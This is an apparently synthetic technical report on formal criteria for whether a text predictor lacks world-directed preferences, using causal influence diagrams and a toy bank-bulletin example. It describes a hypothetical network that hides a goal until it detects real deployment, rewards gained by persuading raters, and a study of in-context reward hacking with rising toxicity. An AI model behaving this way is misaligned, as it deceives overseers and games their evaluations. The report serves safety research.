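# Formal criteria for a model lacking world-directed preferences

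## The claim that a predictor has no preferences about the world

A text predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text before it. Developers first train large language models this way, on a very large collection of human writing. Some researchers in AI safety hold that a system trained only like this has no preferences about the world and is therefore safer than an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions for the results they bring. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, summarise the usual worry about agents, which is that a capable agent will tend to try to stay in operation and gain power because both are useful for almost any goal. A system with no aims in the world would have no reason to pursue either.

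A world-directed preference is a tendency to favour some states of the world outside the model over others and to choose outputs accordingly. A model can affect the world without having such a preference. For example, a weather forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, but this doesn't mean the forecasting software favours that outcome.

The claim applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict. Developers now train language models further. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading models as reinforcement-learning agents tied to a purely predictive "base policy", which is the base model. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their results, and the tie is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the base model's.

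### Next-token prediction and log loss

Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network receives the preceding tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The score at that position is the log loss, −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the network gave to the actual next token x. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a quarter gives two bits, and a probability of one gives zero. The training algorithm, gradient descent, computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the loss, then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it.

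Log loss favours accurate probabilities. Suppose token x follows a given context with frequency p(x). The average loss is then

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy term, H(p), measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If a word follows 80% of the time, a predictor that gives it probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.722 bits. Any higher or lower probability increases the loss, for example to 0.759 bits at 0.7 and 0.786 bits at 0.9.

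### A rumour, a bulletin and a bank

One small example serves for every test in this report. The example and all calculations on it are the report's own.

A rumour about a bank is bad or good with equal probability. A one-word bulletin follows, either "fail" or "hold". Humans used to write the bulletins, choosing "fail" 80% of the time after a bad rumour and 20% of the time after a good one. A text predictor trained on their archive reproduces these rates and now writes the bulletins by sampling from its own probabilities. Depositors read the bulletins, and the bank fails with probability 0.8 after "fail" and 0.3 after "hold". The rumour affects the bank only through the bulletin.

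A causal graph sets this out as a diagram, with one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another:

Rumour → Bulletin → Bank

Each node also has a rule that computes its value from the nodes pointing into it and some random noise. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a structural causal model as the graph, rules and noise together. The missing arrow from Rumour to Bank represents the assumption that depositors respond only to the bulletin.

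An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. This differs from observing the same value. The predictor writes "fail" mostly after bad rumours, so someone who sees a "fail" bulletin should raise the probability of a bad rumour from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who forces the bulletin to be "fail" learns nothing about the rumour, so the probability stays at 0.5. Forcing the word changes the bank's prospects but not the rumour, because effects run only along the arrows.

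| Situation | Probability that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Predictor in use, bad rumour | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Predictor in use, good rumour | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 |
| Predictor in use, overall | 0.55 |
| Bulletin forced to "fail" | 0.80 |
| Bulletin forced to "hold" | 0.30 |

A predictor that always wrote "hold" in the bulletin would lower the failure rate from 55% to 30%, so the predictor has power over what happens to the bank. The table doesn't show whether it favours one outcome for the bank. Causal influence diagrams, which mark some nodes as decisions and others as utilities, give one way to pose that question in terms of incentives.

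### The case for a predictor that wants nothing

The text already exists during training, so the network's outputs cannot change the next word in the archive or the fate of the banks described there. Suppose a network is biased towards rescue and gives "hold" a probability of 0.99 after every rumour. In use it would lower the failure rate to 30.5%, but its average training loss would be 3.33 bits per bulletin, against 0.72 for a network that copies the human rates. Gradient descent would gradually remove the bias, because the loss does not take the bank's survival into account.

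The pseudonymous writer porby (2023) gives the fullest informal statement of this case in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* One objection is that training might teach a network to care about predicting well, even if it does not teach it to care about banks. Such a network could pick an odd word now to make later text easier to guess. In reply, porby argues that log loss penalises the odd word immediately and that no signal from later in the sequence makes up for the penalty. If training instead rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, picking the odd word could increase the reward, and porby accepts that a desire to predict well could then develop.

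A further argument rests on the breadth of the training text. Suppose a predictor is trained on the games of a chess player and of an antichess player, who aims to lose pieces. If the antichess player's preferences influence its predictions of an ordinary game, those predictions are bad and training weakens the influence. Each set of preferences ends up tied to the context where it improves prediction. When the training text also includes thousands of writers with opposed aims, computer programs and logs of physical measurements, hardly any preference about the world improves prediction across all of it. porby acknowledges that a predictor trained only to reproduce one particular human would inherit that human's preferences.

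Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between predicting agents and being one, and call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no preference among the outcomes its predictions bring about. They do not think ordinary next-token training ensures this, since a network that imitates human writing may also pick up human drives. In the bank example, if the human writers had slanted their bulletins to protect the bank, the 80% and 20% would already reflect that effort, and a model that copied them faithfully would continue it.

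In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. By their account, most of these arguments depend on a subroutine inside the imitator coming to pursue its own goals. Log loss on the archive cannot rule this out. A network could match the human rates perfectly on archive text, with the same training loss of 0.72 bits, and still write "hold" whenever some cue shows that the bulletin is going out to real depositors. According to porby, this outcome is possible but hard to reach, because training would penalise a stray goal throughout the long period when the network was still too weak to hide it.

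That is a judgement about what gradient descent tends to find, and porby offers no proof of it. There is also no general theory that could predict from a system's training which utility function the system will in effect maximise. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists any such theory as a future advance. Until one exists, the loss function gives a reason to expect indifference, but a separate test is needed to establish whether a given network is indifferent.

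### Goal agnosticism

porby calls a system goal agnostic if it "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states". Such a system is best described by a utility function that assigns value only to the mapping from input to output, which for a predictor is the mapping from a context to probabilities. The definition also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour have a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. The standard for "negligible" is strict, comparable to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash.

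The utility function here is the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern one from decision theory, which assigns a number to each outcome. *Math for AI safety* gives the four axioms behind it: any two lotteries over outcomes are comparable, preferences are not circular, small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change the preference between them. Anyone whose preferences obey these axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

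The definition's first requirement rules out only unconditional preferences about the world. To explain the word "unconditional", porby describes a deliberately bad machine in which a switch chooses between two bots. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot produces whatever leads to the worst outcome. The machine has no unconditional preference about the world, because everything it does depends on the switch. It meets the first requirement but is plainly dangerous, so the definition adds a second requirement, about random samples. A language model's prompt works like a switch with an astronomical number of positions, very few of which yield a DevilBot. Someone who searches for one of those positions may still find it, and the definition doesn't protect against that.

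The verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the discussion under the FAQ, porby tells a questioner to "draw a box around the specific agent under consideration". A box around the training algorithm contains something that can count as having preferences about an object outside itself, namely the network it shapes. A box around the network may contain a goal-agnostic system. A box around the persona, the character or writer whose text the network is producing, may contain something with strong views about the world. This difference between network and persona matters a good deal for chatbots. Similarly, a bare thermostat is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but a thermostat together with a setting of 72 degrees is not. In the bank example, the box could hold the trained predictor alone or the predictor plus a fixed instruction to write as an official determined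 to calm depositors, and the verdict could differ between the two even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

Definitions that rely on utility functions face a well-known difficulty, because any behaviour maximises some reward. For any rule π that assigns an output to each situation, we can define a reward R that is 1 when the output is the one π prescribes and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π then maximises R. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) observes that one can represent any deterministic behaviour as the uniquely optimal solution to some control problem. The bank predictor maps each rumour to fixed probabilities, so it maximises a reward that is 1 for answering a bad rumour with 0.8 or a good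 one with 0.2, and 0 for any other answer.

At the other extreme, a utility function can give every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every system maximises this function too, and it yields no predictions.

This difficulty, the triviality problem, affects goal agnosticism in two ways. porby acknowledges that a utility function about input and output alone fits a human being as well as it fits a predictor, so the existence of such a description shows nothing. Goal agnosticism instead requires that no description in terms of unconditional preferences about the world be available. But such descriptions are always available too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a system into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, and prove that for any behaviour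 and any reward some planner connects the two. The bank predictor, for example, could be described as wanting the bank to survive but being very bad at acting on that preference. If the definition is read literally, then, nothing qualifies as goal agnostic.

One way to address this problem is to admit only simple descriptions, and porby does require the input–output utility function to be among the simplest ways to describe the system. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given a program for the behaviour itself, a few extra lines generate the reward R and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A few other lines generate a zero reward and a planner that ignores rewards. Empty descriptions like these are therefore among the shortest for any behaviour,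 including a human's. The result is semi-formal and assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann were asking how a machine could learn what humans value, but their result applies directly here, since a test of simplicity alone would make people as goal agnostic as predictors. They propose adding assumptions about rewards and planners that observation cannot supply.

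Restricting what the utility function may refer to does have force. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) locates the triviality in utility functions that range over whole histories of actions. Suppose instead that the function may depend only on the rumour and on the bank's fate, with value u(F) if the bank fails and u(S) if it survives. Let q be the probability that the predictor gives to "fail". The bank then fails with probability 0.3 + 0.5q, and the expected utility is

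0.3 u(F) + 0.7 u(S) + 0.5q [u(F) − u(S)].

This is a straight line in q, so a system that preferred failure would do best at q = 1, and one that preferred survival would do best at q = 0. The predictor's actual values, 0.8 and 0.2, can be optimal only if the line is flat. This means u(F) = u(S) after either rumour, so under these rules the predictor is indifferent to whether the bank fails.

Either of two changes makes the result fail. If the rules allow a planner that makes mistakes, the same numbers fit a system that wants the bank to fail after bad rumours and survive after good ones, but picks the wrong word one time in five. And if a broken printer that prints "hold" every day replaces the predictor, its output is exactly what a system that wants the bank to survive would choose. Limiting the variables rules out a preference about the bank for the predictor but not for the printer. Ruling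 it out for the printer requires asking what it would do if circumstances were different, for instance if "hold" were the word that set off the panic.

Jørgensen and colleagues include that question in their definition of a non-trivial agent. Such an agent must respond optimally to its utility function, and its way of choosing must differ between at least two settings of the rules that govern the rest of the model. The printer does not meet the second condition.

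Real systems may still have goals. *Math for AI safety* notes that competition may over time select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. But because of the triviality problem, we can't infer that a system wants something just because some utility function fits it, or that it is indifferent to the world just because it can be described without mentioning the world.

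### Where a criterion can look

A usable criterion therefore has to limit which variables, counterfactuals or internal structures count. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on such choices. An observer must decide where the system ends, which causal variables to use, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. In the paper's example, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof for later work. It calls the choices arbitrary, which may be too strong, because it also mentions that one could choose by how well the resulting description predicts or explains what the system does.

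The formal criteria in the literature look for evidence in four places.

- **The training setup.** For the bank predictor, the question is whether any update to the network depended on what became of a bank after a bulletin. The answer lies in the training procedure, and one can find it without running the network.
- **Behaviour under changed conditions.** An experimenter changes how depositors react, so that "hold" now causes the failures, and checks whether the bulletins change. The outcome can depend on whether the predictor gets a chance to retrain.
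- **Fit to a utility function.** Here one asks how much better the bulletins can be forecast by assuming that the writer pursues a given outcome for the bank than by assuming that it picks words at random.
- **Internal computation.** The network may or may not work out the bank's likely fate on the way to choosing a word, and the choice may or may not depend on the result.

Criteria about behavior, internals and training can give different results even for one small predictor. A two-entry lookup table and a network that simulates the depositors in detail before outputting 0.8 would produce identical bulletins, so any utility function would fit both equally well. Only examining their internals would tell them apart. Two networks with identical weights could also come from different training procedures, one that only compared outputs with the archive and another that rewarded a particular fate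 for the bank but happened to produce the same weights. A criterion about training would distinguish these networks, even though they would always behave alike after training.

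## Control incentives in causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. A decision node stands for a choice, a utility node for a quantity that the choice should maximise, and a chance node for any other variable. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the decision-maker observes the variable at the other end before choosing. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

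As in a structural causal model, rules and random noise determine the value of each chance and utility node. A decision node has no rule until someone supplies a policy, which turns the observations into a choice. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call a policy optimal if it maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes. The diagram records only which variables may directly influence which others, so many sets of probabilities fit the same diagram.

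Marking a node as a decision is already an interpretation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) relates this to two "stances" described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An ordinary causal graph can represent the physical stance, which explains a system by its mechanics, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as if it pursued a goal. A diagram of a text predictor can therefore establish what the predictor would have reason to influence if it pursued its score, but not that it does pursue it.

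### Value of control, response incentives and control incentives

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects the test results both directly and through attendance. Attendance also depends on student illness, which the lecturer can't know about in advance, and on the number of graduate students in the class, which the lecturer does know. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, which don't affect the test results.

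A variable X has positive value of control if the decision-maker could do better by choosing the rule for X as well as the policy. Let π be a policy, U the total utility, and g a new rule for X that uses the same inputs as the old one. The condition is

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with rule g].

The lecturer would benefit from controlling student illness, so illness can have positive value of control even though the lecturer cannot affect it. Value of control is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from making its opponent resign at once, whether or not it could do so.

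A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the noise, intervening on X changes the decision while the policy stays the same. In the example, the number of graduate students can have a response incentive. Student illness can't, because no information about it reaches the lecturer, and the paper reviews can't, because an optimal policy can ignore them.

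To apply the graphical criteria for these two concepts, we first delete all superfluous information links. A link is superfluous if the observation adds nothing to what the decision and the other observations already reveal about the utilities that the decision can affect. The original diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if the pruned diagram has a directed path, meaning one that follows the arrows, from X to a utility node. It admits a response incentive on X if and only if the pruned diagram has a directed path from X to the decision.

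An instrumental control incentive requires that X be both useful to influence and possible to influence. Let X(d) be the value that X would take under an alternative decision d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility that would result if X took that value while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. This is a nested counterfactual, because the value put into one "what if" question comes from another. In a given context, meaning a given set of observed values, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if every optimal policy satisfies

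E[U(X(d)) | context] ≠ E[U | context].

Carey and colleagues, who use the shorter name "control incentive", state that the context must have positive probability and that one alternative decision d is enough. The later paper leaves both conditions implicit.

In an introduction written for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the decision. The first affects the environment only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on X if changing the first copy changes the expected utility. For the lecturer, this means comparing the actual test results with the results if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online.

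### Why the path criterion works

Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. X may itself be that utility node.

The "only if" half makes the criterion sound, meaning that there is never an incentive without a path. If no such path exists, then either no directed path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility. In the first case, changing the decision does not change X, so X(d) equals X for every setting of the noise. In the second, changing X does not change the utility. Either way, U(X(d)) equals U for every setting of the noise, so the two expected values are equal. This argument uses no probabilities and holds for every policy, optimal or not.

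The "if" half makes the criterion complete, meaning that no stricter rule based on the graph alone could be correct. Suppose a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the choice 0, that 0 would pass along the rest of the path and the utility would be 0. The two expected values differ, so at least one set of rules for this diagram produces an incentive.

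### A bulletin scored against a human's word

Suppose that after each rumour a human writer also chooses a word, which only the scoring software sees. The predictor's bulletin goes out to depositors and earns 1 if it matches the human's word and 0 otherwise. The decision node is Bulletin, the utility node is Score, and the arrows are

Rumour → Bulletin → Score

Rumour → Human's word → Score

Bulletin → Bank

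In this imitation diagram, no directed path leads from the bulletin to the human's word, and no arrow leaves the bank. The path criterion therefore rules out a control incentive on the word or the bank, and the only control incentive is on the score. The result would be the same if "fail" made the bank collapse every time, because the proof does not depend on the probabilities.

Every optimal policy outputs "fail" after a bad rumour and "hold" after a good one, for an expected score of 0.8, so there is a response incentive on the rumour. Under log loss, the decision would be a probability instead of a word, and the best choices would be 0.8 and 0.2, as in the archive. The software would then draw the bulletin from that probability. The bank would still have no outgoing arrow, so the conclusion about it would not change.

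The predictor's words therefore depend closely on events in the world, although changing those events would not raise its score. A response incentive requires a path from the world to the decision, whereas a control incentive requires a path from the decision through some part of the world to the utility. The rumour has only the incoming path, and the path from the bulletin to the bank does not continue to the score.

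If the predictor could choose the human's word, it could always predict it correctly, raising its expected score from 0.8 to 1. The human's word therefore has a value of control of 0.2, even though the predictor cannot affect it.

### A bulletin rewarded when the bank survives

Now suppose that the system that writes the bulletins earns 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails, with no human word to match. The arrows of this rescue diagram form a single chain:

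Rumour → Bulletin → Bank → Reward

Writing "hold" has an expected reward of 0.7 and writing "fail" has 0.2, whatever the rumour, so the only optimal policy is to write "hold" every time. Once the word is known, the rumour gives no further information about the reward, so the link from Rumour to Bulletin is unnecessary and there is no response incentive on the rumour.

To compute the nested counterfactual, we need a rule for when the bank fails as well as its failure probabilities. Suppose the depositors have ten equally likely moods. In moods 1 to 3 they empty the bank after either word, in moods 4 to 8 they empty it only after "fail", and in moods 9 and 10 they never do. This rule gives the bank's original failure rates.

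Under the optimal policy the word is "hold", and the bank survives in seven moods out of ten. If the word stays "hold" but the bank meets the fate it would have had after "fail", it survives in only two moods out of ten, so the expected reward falls from 0.7 to 0.2. This happens after either rumour, so there is a control incentive on the bank.

| Diagram | Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Control incentive |
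|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Rumour | Possible in the diagram, 0 with these numbers | Yes | No |
| Imitation | Human's word | 0.2 | No | No |
| Imitation | Bank | None | No | No |
| Rescue | Rumour | None | No | No |
| Rescue | Bank | 0.3 | No | Yes |

Here the system has an incentive to control the world but no incentive to respond to it. Its output matches that of the broken printer, which prints "hold" every day. The two differ in the reward node, which the modeller added, so the analysis is only as reliable as the evidence that this reward shaped the system.

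### What it means for a diagram to admit an incentive

If a diagram does not admit an incentive, no set of probabilities consistent with the diagram produces one. If it does admit an incentive, at least one such set produces it, but the actual set may not. For example, suppose depositors ignored the bulletins and the bank failed 55% of the time after either word. The rescue diagram would still have its path through the bank, but both words would earn 0.45, so there would be no incentive.

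Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that no one has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. It may well be present almost always. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that variables which a graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and both Carey and Everitt et al. (2019) suggest that a similar proof might work for incentives.

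The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for matching the human's word and a further 0.1 if the bank survives. After a bad rumour, the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82 for "fail" and 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.27 for "hold". The best policy is still to write "fail" after bad rumours and "hold" after good ones, as in the imitation diagram. But there is now a control incentive on the bank, because if the word stayed "fail" and the bank survived with the 0.7 probability that follows "hold", the expected reward would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Writing "hold" after a bad rumour would be better only if the survival bonus exceeded 1.2.

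This example also shows how control incentives differ from intent. Under definitions that Carey discusses, a system intends to influence a variable if that influence is part of the reason its policy does better than some alternative. After a bad rumour, writing "fail" makes the bank less likely to survive, so the effect on the bank can't be the reason to prefer "fail" to "hold". There is still a control incentive, because a different effect on the bank would change the reward. Intent and control incentives have the same graphical criterion, so telling them apart requires the model's numerical values as well as its graph.

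The path criterion can conclusively establish negative claims, such as the claim that a text predictor has no stake in the state of the world. It is much weaker as evidence that a system will try to control something.

### What a verdict covers

A verdict applies to policies that are optimal for the utility written into the diagram. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. A more serious gap for the question of hidden preferences is that a policy can do anything in contexts that have zero probability and still be optimal. The network that switches to "hold" when a cue indicates that real depositors are reading is an optimal imitator as long as the cue never appears in training. The imitation diagram shows that influencing the bank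 would not have improved the network's score, but not what the network does when the cue appears.

A decision can also affect a variable on which there is no control incentive. In the imitation diagram, the bank fails more often under the optimal policy than it would if the bulletin were always "hold". Carey introduces impact incentives to cover such side effects. There is an impact incentive on X, relative to a chosen baseline policy, if every optimal policy makes X differ from its baseline value by more than a set amount under some setting of the noise. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X whenever both X and a utility node are downstream of the decision, as the bank and a utility node are in both diagrams.

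Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for that variable. The best imitator of writers who always chose "hold" to calm depositors would have no control incentive on the bank, but it would produce the same bulletins as the system in the rescue diagram.

The definitions apply to one decision at a time, but a language model makes a new choice for every token. Carey shows that if we treat all the other decisions as chance nodes and no path meets the criterion for an incentive, the decision has no incentive of that kind in the full problem either. *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to reinforcement learning in this way, one step at a time. An ordinary agent choosing an action has control incentives on the current state and reward and on all later ones, while an agent trained by the paper's method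 has them only on the current state and reward.

Finally, the diagram's arrows have to be correct. If the human in the imitation diagram chose a word after hearing what happened to the bank, there would be an arrow from Bank to Human's word. A path would then run from the bulletin through the bank and the human's word to the score, and the diagram would admit a control incentive on the bank. The choice of decision node also matters, because one component of a larger learning system can act as if it had an incentive that the single-decision criterion misses. A real language model is trained in several stages, and the arrows may differ at each stage.

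## Diagrams of one language model in training, fine-tuning and use

A language model passes through several causal settings before anyone reads its bulletins. It first predicts text from a fixed archive. Developers may then reward it for whole replies, and finally they freeze its weights and release it. Each setting needs its own diagram, and the verdict about the bank can differ between settings.

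In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew such diagrams for whole ways of training and using AI systems. In these, a directed path should generally run from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could change Y. The modeller still decides which variables to merge, split or leave out.

| Stage | Arrow that matters | Control incentive on the bank |
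|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | No arrow from a prediction to later text | No |
| Pretraining on text partly by earlier models | Earlier model's output to corpus | No, for the model in training |
| Reinforcement learning | Reply to rater's belief to reward | Only if the rater learns the bank's fate |
| Frozen model in use | Output to world to next prompt | Undefined, as there is no utility node |
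| Choice of a model to release | Effects of outputs to release | Yes, if release counts as the utility |

### Pretraining on a fixed corpus

Everitt and colleagues' supervised learning diagram is like the imitation diagram, but with a question instead of the rumour and a label instead of the human's word. Pretraining is a long series of such questions, and each label becomes part of the next question.

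To see how the questions connect, suppose the bank archive records one more word after each bulletin, "failed" or "survived", and that past depositors reacted as today's do. The network makes two predictions per rumour:

Rumour → First prediction → First loss

Rumour → Human's word → First loss

Human's word → Second prediction → Second loss

Human's word → Bank's fate → Second loss

The network makes its second prediction after seeing the word that a human wrote, whatever it predicted first. Engineers call this teacher forcing, which *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect* describes as showing the model only correct outputs during training. If the network gives "fail" a probability of 1% and the archive has "fail", its loss is high, but its next context still contains "fail". The first prediction therefore has only one outgoing arrow, to its own loss, and there is no control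 incentive on the bank's fate or on any later text.

One extra arrow would change this. Suppose the software sampled a word from the first prediction, sent it to real depositors, and scored the second prediction on what then happened to their bank, while still scoring the first prediction against a human's word. What happens to the bank is easier to predict after "fail" (an average loss of 0.72 bits, at a failure rate of 0.8) than after "hold" (0.88 bits, at 0.3), so writing "fail" would lower the loss on the second word by about 0.16 bits. The probabilities of "fail" that minimise the total loss would move from 80% to about 81.7% after a bad rumour, and from 20% to about 21.9% after a good one. This small shift towards bank failures would come entirely from the new arrow.

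A comment under the post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates the same point with a toy model. One component predicts the first item of a sequence and another predicts the second. During training, the second component receives the true first item. Even if a first item of 0 made the second item trivial to predict, training would not push the first component to predict 0 more often.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that people often conflate teacher-forced training with autoregressive inference, in which the words the network samples become part of its later context. The difference that matters for incentives is the arrow from output to later context, which is present in ordinary use but absent in pretraining.

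### A corpus that contains text by earlier models

Suppose the predictor's bulletins, and news reports about the banks they affected, end up in the archive on which developers train its successor. This creates a new path:

Earlier model's bulletin → Bank → News report → Successor's loss

The corpus is complete before the successor's training begins, so there is still no arrow from the successor's predictions to the corpus, and the verdict for the successor is the same as for human text. The path starts at the earlier model's decision. It would create an incentive for the earlier model only if the successor's loss counted as the earlier model's utility, and nobody updates the earlier model's weights on that loss.

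The case is less clear when developers keep training the same network on text that it has influenced. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would come to perform that behaviour at rates above chance, given enough capacity and training. Here, an incentive to make future text predictable is present. Ordinary gradient descent tends to leave it hidden, because each update treats the text as fixed and only moves the predictions towards it.

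*How LLMs are and are not myopic* expresses more concern, arguing that nobody knows what a model should output when the text it predicts is its own. The post also reports that larger models often begin to write as a language model would, because generated text drifts away from human text. Commenters asked for a reproducible demonstration, but the replies offered only informal experience.

A corpus can also favour an outcome that no model has an incentive to bring about. Suppose archivists keep only the records of banks that survived. "Hold" is more common in those records, so a successor trained on them writes "fail" after 53% of bad rumours instead of 80%, and the next successor does so after 25%. The bank failure rate falls from 55% to 45% and then to 37%. This tendency to save banks comes from the archivists' selection of records. Every model minimised log loss on a fixed corpus, and the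 diagram for each one has no path from its predictions through the bank to its loss.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled text

Reinforcement learning replaces the archive with text that the network samples. Each early word becomes part of the context for later words, and a person or a reward model scores the finished reply. If the network writes a sentence of explanation before its bulletin, the main arrows are

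Rumour → Explanation → Bulletin → Reward

Explanation → Rater's belief → Reward

Bulletin → Bank

The explanation can raise the reward by changing the later word or by changing what the rater believes, so the diagram admits a control incentive on both. Suppose the rater gives a reward of 1 when they think the bulletin is right. Without an explanation, they think "fail" is right after 80% of bad rumours, but a persuasive explanation of either word makes them agree with it 95% of the time. The network then averages a reward of 0.95 with any word it argues for, so the response incentive on the rumour disappears and training no longer favours accuracy.

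The diagram still admits no control incentive on the bank, provided the rater scores the reply before anyone knows whether the bank will survive. If the rater scores it the next morning, after reading that the bank survived, the diagram gains an arrow from Bank to Rater's belief. It then admits a control incentive on the bank, as the imitation diagram did when the human first heard whether the bank had survived.

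Everitt and colleagues also draw a diagram for reward modelling, in which a system learns its reward from human feedback while it acts. The feedback depends on the person's preferences and on everything the system has done so far, and it determines later rewards. An action can therefore increase later rewards by changing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat the preferences as fixed. Krueger and colleagues consider the case where preferences can change, so a system could score better by making them easier to satisfy.

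Developers can remove the arrow from outputs to later contexts and still use reinforcement learning. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs over several attempts, with test results as feedback after each attempt. A reference model produced the earlier attempts in advance. The model in training wrote only the next program and earned a reward for that program alone, so it had no control incentive on later contexts. Chen and colleagues prove that, compared with training on whole sequences, this method lowers average reward by at most on the order of T√η, where T is the number of attempts and η limits how far the model can move from the reference model.

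### A frozen model in use

In use, the software samples a bulletin, depositors react, and the next day's prompt may report the result:

Prompt → Bulletin → Bank → Next prompt → Next bulletin

Nobody computes a loss or a reward when the model is in use, so the diagram for this stage has no utility node. A control incentive is a difference in expected utility, so it is undefined in this diagram, and it would be a mistake to report it as absent.

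Everitt and colleagues concede that the system's utility is "a kind of fiction" once the weights are frozen, but argue that the system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so incentives derived from that reward still predict its behaviour. For example, a supervised system would keep answering as if its answers did not affect the labels, even where they do. On this view, we can copy the utility node from the training diagram into the diagram for use, and the text predictor again has no incentive to control the bank.

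That step relies on an assumption about how the network generalises. The network that switches to "hold" when real depositors are reading had the same training utility as a faithful copier, but the borrowed utility node mispredicts its behaviour.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* proposes giving language models a small game in which cooperating lowers the present reward and raises the next one. Krueger and colleagues designed the game to compare learning algorithms, which come with a reward. A frozen model is difficult to test directly because its goal has to come from a prompt or from further training on the present reward alone. If a prompted model cooperates, it may only be imitating a far-sighted person.

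The arrow from output to context can also change behaviour without any incentive. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A model learns from the expert's record but does not see where the prize is. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always held the prize in the record, although the true probability is one half. The model has treated its own choice as evidence instead of as an intervention.

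The bank predictor can make the same mistake. Without access to the rumour, it writes "fail" half the time. If it then describes the rumour, it will describe a bad one with probability 0.8. A longer report that began with "fail" would become more pessimistic because of that word, and this could look to an observer like an effort to alarm depositors.

### In-context reward hacking

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studied frozen models in loops where the prompt states a goal. Let R measure the stated goal and S a harmful side effect. A sequence of world states from w₀ to wₙ exhibits optimisation if R(w₀) < R(wₙ), and in-context reward hacking if both R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ).

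In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets on 100 news topics in the style of four news outlets. In each round it tried to write a more engaging tweet than the last. GPT-3.5, acting as the audience, chose between the two, and the winner went into the next prompt. Over about ten rounds, both engagement and toxicity rose, though average toxicity scores stayed low, roughly between 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the rise in toxicity but did not eliminate it. Among three Claude 3 models, the rise was greater in larger models.

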